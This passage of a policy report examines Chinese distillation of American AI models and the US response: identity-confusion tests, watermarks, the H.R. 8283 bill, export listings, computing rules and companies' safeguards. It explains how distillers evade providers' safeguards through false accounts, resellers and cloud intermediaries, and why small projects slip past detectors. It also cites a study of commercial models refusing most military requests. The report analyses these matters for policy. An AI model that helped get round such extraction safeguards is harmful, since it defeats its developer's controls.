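| Llama 3.1 70B, after assistant training | Meta | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, after assistant training | Alibaba | 0.0% |

Claude and Doubao, a model from ByteDance, gave almost no suspicious replies. Lee and colleagues checked samples of the automatic judgements by hand and agreed with at least 96% of those the strict test had marked as false identities. The test therefore measures confusion about identity fairly well, but it is harder to infer distillation from that confusion.

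Before Meta trained Llama to act as an assistant, its 70-billion-parameter version claimed a false identity about as often as R1 did. At that stage, a model has mainly learned to continue text from the web and other large collections. Since late 2022, people have posted huge numbers of conversations in which an AI introduces itself as ChatGPT, so a model can learn from them that an AI asked for its name often says "ChatGPT". Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, and that some of their prompts may have pushed models into playing a role.

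The test can miss distillation too. Microsoft openly used GPT's outputs to train its Phi-4 model, but Phi-4's replies usually named Microsoft as its developer, sometimes together with OpenAI. Lee and colleagues infer that Microsoft had carefully prepared the training data about identity. A Chinese developer that wanted to hide which model it had distilled could do the same, for instance by deleting every answer containing the word "Claude".

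Of Qwen-Max's false identities, 32% involved Claude, whereas the open Qwen2.5 models mostly named GPT. Claude's name was much rarer than ChatGPT's on the web in 2024, so this is better evidence of training on Claude's answers. It does not show that Alibaba collected those answers itself, because other people had published sets of conversations with Claude. The tested version of Qwen-Max also dates from September 2024, well before the campaigns that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

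Repeating the test on a company's online service now poses another problem, because a reply that begins "I am Claude" may be true if Moonshot or DeepSeek forwards the question to Claude. Testers can avoid this by downloading the model's weights and running the model themselves.

In their other test, the researchers compared each model's answers with GPT-4o's. A language model rated their similarity in style, logic and content from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10 and Qwen-Max 4.17, close to the 4.24 for an earlier version of GPT-4o. Claude scored 3.74 and Llama 3.63. But the order changed when the researchers simply counted shared word pairs. Phi-4, the known student, came first with 0.277, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.220, close to Llama's 0.213.

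The similarity ratings also did poorly on the 70-billion-parameter version of R1, whose teacher is known to be the full R1. On mathematics problems, it scored 3.78 for similarity to the full R1 and 3.76 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview, so the ratings barely distinguished its teacher from an unrelated model. A high score may just mean that two good models solve a problem in the same sensible way.

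A hidden watermark would be better evidence. Suppose an American developer secretly marks half of all words and adjusts its model to choose marked words 60% of the time. A thousand words of ordinary text will contain about 500 marked words, give or take 16, while the model's text will contain about 600. A second model trained on enough of that text may develop the same preference. Finding the preference in a Chinese model would suggest that its training data included the American model's answers, but those answers could again have come from web pages where other people posted them. To show that a company had collected the answers itself, the American developer would need a separate watermark for the suspect accounts.

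### How much distillation contributes

US officials and researchers disagree more about how important distillation is than about whether it happens. The September advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, calls the campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. But Kratsios had conceded in his April memo that the copies do not match the full abilities of the American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

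CNAS argues mainly that the companies are skilled, well funded and in fierce competition, so it would be "a remarkable strategic error" to put so much effort into something that did not help them. This shows that the companies expect a benefit, but they may expect only a small one. At Claude Opus 4.6's list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, Lambert's highest estimate of 400 billion tokens would cost between $2 million and $10 million. Alibaba alone plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. A modest improvement would justify the expense, although the companies also risked sanctions and damage to their reputations.

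CNAS also cites a Fudan University researcher, who said Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer, who appeared to confirm that the practice is widespread. China has fewer companies that sell expert-written examples and practice problems for training, which gives its developers a reason to get them from American models. Epoch AI found that distillation improved publicly available models on particular tests. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, but it gives no figures.

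Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House Select Committee on China in April that the distillation campaigns were serious but "do not fully explain" Chinese progress. Chan pointed to original engineering that American researchers recognise, such as DeepSeek's method for working out which parts of a long text matter with less computation, which Zhipu adopted. Moonshot designed a method that lets a model handle up to a million tokens with much less computation. Chan also listed smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad among the likely reasons Chinese companies have stayed close behind.

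These inventions are public, so other researchers can test them, which they can't do with Anthropic's records. But most of the inventions make models cheaper to train or run, whereas distillation supplies good examples to learn from, so a company can need both. Neither Chan, who says distillation can improve models only "to a limited extent", nor CNAS provides a measurement. They could both be right if distillation is an important cause among several. The published evidence does not fully support the advisory's word "core".

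The size of distillation's effect may be clearest when distillation becomes harder. In November 2026 Reuters reported that Zhipu had missed its target of releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month. One person familiar with the matter said that stronger safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, Zhipu had relied on American models' answers enough that losing them helped delay the release.

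The delay so far is short, and the source, who is anonymous, named safeguards as only part of the cause. Zhipu still hoped to finish the model by the end of the year until new US limits on renting computing power abroad threatened to push it into 2027. In the meantime, it released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size. With a delay like this, the PLA would wait some months longer to download a better model.

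Moonshot seems more vulnerable to losing computing power than to safeguards against distillation. It expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that safeguards have also slowed its work, but Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that it began distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. Reuters does not identify the Meta models. If they include the open-weight Muse Spark Open, Moonshot can run that model on its own computers, where safeguards on Meta's servers would not slow it down.

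## What governments and companies have done, and which cases it would reach

American companies and officials designed most of their 2026 response to stop large commercial campaigns. The military-linked projects were far smaller, and several never sent a request to an American company. The rule on overseas computing is the only government measure in the table that places binding limits on companies.

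| Measure | Legal force | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum | Commits federal agencies to act, but carries no penalties | Issued 23 April 2026 |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Would create a public list of attackers and allow sanctions | Passed by a House committee in April; not law in mid-November |
| Entity List designation of DeepSeek and others | Would require a licence for exports to them | Government reportedly decided against it in June |
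| AI Cyber Defense Act | Would produce voluntary standards | Announced in October |
| Commerce Department rule on overseas computing | Binding | In force since 19 November |
| House joint report | None | Published 20 November |
| Information-sharing among US developers | Voluntary | Under way, but limited |
| Anthropic's new safeguards | The company's own decision | Announced 12 October |

### The memorandum and the bill

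Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) calls the April memorandum the first major US response to the AI companies' complaints. Michael Kratsios addressed it to the heads of federal departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, so it gives no orders to American or Chinese AI companies. In it, the administration promises to share what it knows about distillation campaigns, help developers coordinate their defences, and "explore" ways to hold foreign organisations accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the think tank IAPS, recommends that the White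 House add specific accountability mechanisms and address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

H.R. 8283 would go further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the bill's original text, defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to train or improve another model. The extraction must also involve at least one of the following:

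- getting round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- using fraudulent or unauthorised credentials
- breaking terms that specifically forbid training other models on the outputs

The definition sets no minimum number of requests. The government would have 180 days to identify the attackers and the resellers that supply them with accounts. It would then publish a list of those that had carried out attacks in the past year. The president could freeze their property in the United States but would not have to.

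Officials would also have to vote on adding attackers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. In the original text, the vote is required only for attacks that take place after the government completes its assessment. The campaigns of early 2026 would therefore not require a vote, though the Commerce Department could use its existing powers against the companies responsible.

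According to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43 to 0. The amendments may have changed some of these details. On 15 November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the bill (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

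A newer bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would require less. According to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, a Republican and a Democrat announced it in October, and it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for preventing one.

### Blacklisting and computing power

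According to news reports in June, the administration decided not to add DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had still not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argued in March for listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The legal threshold is low, since officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation has acted against US security or foreign policy interests. But the article acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, for which the US has few substitutes.

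Zhipu's case suggests that a listing alone would do little to stop distillation. The Commerce Department listed the company in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation. Anthropic says Zhipu still conducted 3.4 million exchanges with Claude in June and July 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that NIST has since identified Zhipu's newest model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. A listing restricts exports to a company, but it doesn't stop the company from buying access to Claude through a reseller, or the PLA from downloading the company's models.

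The Commerce Department's computing rule may do more to slow Chinese developers. Export controls had limited the chips they could buy, but they could still use American chips in other countries. Just Security describes Chinese companies renting computing power through intermediaries and physically carrying training data to Southeast Asia. The rule restricts Chinese access to such overseas computing and could delay Zhipu's next large model into 2027.

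The rule also affects distillation, because a developer needs chips to train on the answers it collects. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, supports H.R. 8283, arguing that distillation lets China get around the chip controls. This is partly right because, as CNAS points out, an American company's servers generate the answers, which frees the Chinese developer's own chips for other uses. But the developer must still train and run the model that learns from those answers.

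None of this would have hindered the small military-linked projects. Su and McMillan needed 10.5 hours on one workstation to train the American model that Unit 96941 seems to have followed, and the defence university's student model for drones took up 77 kilobytes. A closed military network could not use a rented data centre abroad anyway.

### What the House chairmen recommend

The joint report by two House committees makes 12 recommendations, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and creating an "AI bill of materials" that would show which models a product contains. These measures would protect American users of Chinese models but would not affect the PLA's use of American ones. Another group of recommendations, listed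 in the report's table of contents under "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction", is closer to the purpose of H.R. 8283.

One of the chairmen's recommendations, a national initiative to build American open-weight models, could help the PLA. The initiative is meant to give companies an alternative to Chinese models, but a Chinese military laboratory could download the American models too, as the ChatBIT team did with Llama. The initiative might still be worthwhile if it kept American companies from depending on Chinese models.

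### What the companies have done

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Bloomberg reported in April that they limited what they shared because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed, according to Just Security. Competitors that exchange information can be accused of collusion. Just Security expects courts to accept narrow exchanges about security, but says cautious company lawyers will restrict these exchanges without official guidance. It proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue a joint statement, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014.

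Information sharing between AI companies is most useful when a distiller spreads its work across several providers, because each company sees only part of the campaign. It adds little when a university team asks one company's model for a few thousand answers.

In October, Anthropic announced new safeguards meant to make it harder to extract Claude's reasoning and use it to train another model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that they have reduced the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes the company's more specific claim that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens".

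Anthropic can count only the distillers it recognises, so the true reduction could be smaller. Distillers can also move to another company's models, as Moonshot reportedly has. Still, the delay to Zhipu's model and Moonshot's reported difficulties suggest the American companies' safeguards are having some effect.

These measures would have had less effect on the three military-linked papers that name a US model as the teacher. Only Li and colleagues at Xidian wanted the teacher model's reasoning, and GPT-3.5 included it in its ordinary answers. Customers can train a model on any useful answers a company sells them.

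### A few thousand requests from a university

The Xidian project is a good test of these measures because its method is public and one of its researchers worked in an armed police laboratory. The team needed about 26,000 solutions from GPT-3.5 for its largest training set. At its peak rate, Alibaba sent that many requests to Claude in about 12 minutes.

Under the original text of H.R. 8283, the project would probably count as an attack, because OpenAI did not offer its service in China and the bill sets no minimum size. But the researchers finished by April 2024, so the project would be too old for the public list, which goes back only one year, and for the vote on the Entity List. The president could still freeze the researchers' American property, if they have any. A similar project today would be recent enough for the public list, but officials might not learn of it until the paper appeared,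 after the student model had been built.

CNAS defines adversarial distillation as extraction "at scale", which would exclude a project this small. The White House memorandum also refers to "industrial-scale" campaigns. AI companies generally tolerate distillation for small, less advanced systems, according to The Edge Singapore, so they may see little reason to act against such a project.

Detection works best against large campaigns because their accounts can be linked to one another. Thousands of accounts may share a payment method, send similar requests or switch to a new model on the same day, so an investigator who finds a few of them can use these links to find the rest. A single researcher's account has no such links, and its requests may look ordinary. A teacher preparing exercises might also ask for worked solutions to arithmetic problems, and a software company might also ask for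 thousands of descriptions of its code.

A company that made its detector sensitive enough to catch small projects would also flag many innocent customers. Suppose it has 500,000 customers, and 50 of them are running small, unauthorised distillation projects. A detector that catches 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others would flag 40 real cases and about 2,500 innocent customers. The company would have to investigate more than 60 customers for each project it found. It could justify that work to stop a campaign that threatens its business, but could hardly justify it to stop a project that obtains $45 worth of puzzle solutions.

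The request itself may not be improper. OpenAI allows business customers to train classifiers on its models' outputs, so a moderation company in London could legitimately ask for the same example posts as a university in Taiyuan. The provider can tell them apart only by checking who the customer is and where the request comes from. For the small military-linked projects, these checks are therefore more relevant than limits on volume. OpenAI began blocking access from unsupported countries only after the Xidian paper appeared.

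Even these checks have gaps. Customers can reach many American models through cloud companies such as Amazon, which promises not to share users' requests or the answers "with any model providers". CNAS points out that this promise, which protects a hospital's or a bank's data, may also prevent the model's developer from noticing distillation. The cloud company could look for it instead, but it has less reason to, because its business does not depend on one developer's model staying ahead and it may also sell access to DeepSeek's models.

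Unit 96941 may have repeated an American project that involved two million requests. Today's detectors might well pick up a project that large, particularly if the requests came from one account over a few days.

### Published answers, downloaded weights and Chinese teachers

The unit may instead have downloaded the answers that Su and McMillan had published, which none of the measures would have prevented. H.R. 8283 concerns querying a closed model, and in this case the two American researchers did the querying. They published the answers openly, as scientists are encouraged to do so that others can check their work.

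Keeping Chinese military researchers from training on published model outputs would require restrictions on what American researchers publish. Universities could put large sets of outputs behind a registration page, but any recipient could repost them, as someone did with the original Llama's weights. A restriction would also come too late for GPT-3.5's code summaries, which have been public since 2023.

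ChatBIT falls outside H.R. 8283 because the bill covers only models whose owners keep the weights private, and Meta gave Llama's weights to outside researchers. The Entity List did not prevent the project either. The Commerce Department had listed the Beijing Institute of Technology, where three of ChatBIT's developers worked, in December 2020, more than two years before Llama existed. US export rules generally exempt information that anyone can freely obtain, and being on the list does not stop a Chinese university from downloading a public file.

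The National University of Defence Technology almost certainly used a Chinese model to train its image model for drones, and H.R. 8283 protects only American-owned models. A limit on exports of small Nvidia computers might have inconvenienced the researchers when they tested the drone model. But the university has been on the US Entity List since 2015, and its researchers still obtained an Nvidia computer.

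The measures' best chance of affecting military work is to weaken or delay the next models from DeepSeek or Zhipu. They would not affect models the PLA has already downloaded. Just Security cites an analysis of how abilities taken from American models spread inside China through published techniques and open-weight releases, and notes that controls on individual companies "cannot easily reach" this spread.

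### Copyright or breach of contract

American officials often call unauthorised distillation theft, but it is unclear which law makes it theft. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) notes that there is no clear precedent on whether training on a competitor's outputs infringes intellectual property.

A copyright claim would face several difficulties. The legal scholar Han Shuo points out that copyright does not protect what a model can do, which would make it hard to claim that the student model infringes. The training set contains exact copies of the teacher's answers, and copying them could be infringement if copyright protected them. However, an American appeals court ruled in 2025 that copyright requires a human author, which a chatbot's answer may lack. OpenAI's terms also give customers ownership of the answers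 they receive, so OpenAI would struggle to claim that it owns them.

It is also an open question, according to Just Security, whether systematically collected model answers could qualify as trade secrets. A company normally has to keep a trade secret confidential, and OpenAI sells its models' answers to anyone who pays. Just Security thinks charges of unauthorised computer access fit the commercial campaigns better, because the companies used false identities to get round restrictions. But it doubts that American prosecutors could enforce an indictment against people in China.

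That leaves contract law, which is the clearest basis for a complaint but a weak one, because a contract does not bind a stranger who later downloads a customer's data. Writing for a technology think tank, Maldonado (2026) argues in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* that existing laws are probably not enough against coordinated, state-affiliated extraction. H.R. 8283 is partly an attempt to fill that gap. It would let the US government punish conduct that may currently be only a breach of a private agreement.

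Han wants China to legislate in the opposite direction by creating a compulsory licence for distillation. A compulsory licence lets someone use protected material without the owner's consent for a set fee. American law has one for music, which lets singers record covers of released songs without the songwriter's permission.

Han's proposed licence would protect a Chinese developer from claims in Chinese courts, but a Chinese law could not force OpenAI to keep an account open or answer a question. Distillers already pay for many of the answers they collect, so access is a bigger obstacle for them than price. The licence would be most useful to developers who already have the answers, including those who found them in public datasets. It would also confirm many Americans' suspicion that Beijing approves of distillation.

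### Beijing's position and China's own models

The Chinese government accuses the United States of "hegemonism", its usual term for a powerful country's attempts to dominate others. It also says that American companies distil Chinese models. The Fudan article, an academic commentary rather than an official statement, makes the same accusation and gives the example of Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Anysphere released in March 2026. Outside developers discovered that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. An Anysphere representative later said that about a quarter of the computing used to make Composer 2 had gone into the Chinese base model.

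The example shows that American companies benefit from Chinese work and that Anysphere was slow to acknowledge it, but it does not show distillation. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for others to build on, and Anysphere trained a downloaded copy further, much as the ChatBIT team did with Llama. The example also involved no false accounts, which are central to the American complaint about Moonshot.

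The charge of double standards is stronger when it concerns how American companies trained their own models. Authors sued Anthropic for downloading about 7 million pirated books, and in September 2025 the company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. Three months earlier, a California court had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use. If a developer may train on a novelist's book without permission, it is hard to explain why training on a chatbot's answers should be theft. American companies can more consistently object to how distillers gain access to their models, since Anthropic had to pay for the way it obtained the books.

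The US government also distils American models, according to Maldonado, using ones it has lawfully bought or licensed. The Pentagon has a reason to do so, since commercial models refused up to 98% of operationally relevant military requests in one study. Maldonado considers the government's distillation entirely different from extraction through false accounts, but wants Congress to write the distinction into law.

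China now has its own models to protect. Some military-linked research on model protections aims to keep others from distilling Chinese models. The House committees write that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Doing so would make it harder for China to defend distillation as ordinary learning. Han's compulsory licence could also become awkward for China if other countries copied it and applied it to Chinese models.

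### The case for penalties and the risk to research

Just Security makes the strongest argument for government action. When a company blocks a distiller's account, the distiller can simply open another, so it risks little and may gain a lot. Penalties would increase that risk, and if they were optional, Washington could offer not to impose them if the campaigns stopped. Pat Harrigan, a Republican sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told CyberScoop that China can stay six to 12 months behind the US for 5 to 10% of the cost, then use the savings to overtake it. Harrigan gave no source for these figures, and Alibaba's plans to spend more than $53 billion on AI suggest that Chinese companies are spending heavily.

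Even if the president never imposed a sanction, H.R. 8283 would also require the government to report to Congress on how the campaigns work and what they achieve. This would help because the public has so far had to rely mostly on statements by the American companies. Just Security hopes the report would show how much each Chinese developer depends on distillation.

Objections to the bill concern its breadth and its effects on American companies. Cloud companies would have to check whether their customers had ties to listed developers, and full sanctions could create legal problems for businesses that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Maldonado also warns that the list of attackers would probably rest on what AI companies tell the government, and that a wrongly accused organisation could not rebut evidence it had not seen. Maldonado wants the government to publish a summary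 of its evidence for each name on the list.

The original text could also affect academic researchers. It counts any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack as an "entity of concern", whatever country they live in. The South Korean researchers whose method Li and colleagues adopted had trained small models on an OpenAI model's answers. A team that did the same today with a model whose terms forbid it could meet the definition, even though South Korea is an American ally and the small models were poor at arithmetic. The government would be unlikely to punish such a team, but a university lawyer might still advise against the experiment. American researchers would be outside the definition, even if they broke the same terms.

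The terms vary between companies and change often. If breaking them is enough to count as an attack, a company could widen a federal sanctions law by changing its terms. Maldonado proposes that Congress instead require both deliberate account fraud and a systematic effort to extract a model's abilities, and explicitly protect academic research, open-source development and security testing.

That definition would still cover the campaigns that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba and Moonshot. It would probably exclude many small projects like Xidian's, even when a co-author works for the armed police. The US would give up little by excluding them, because the broader definition would mostly let it punish these researchers after they finished their work.
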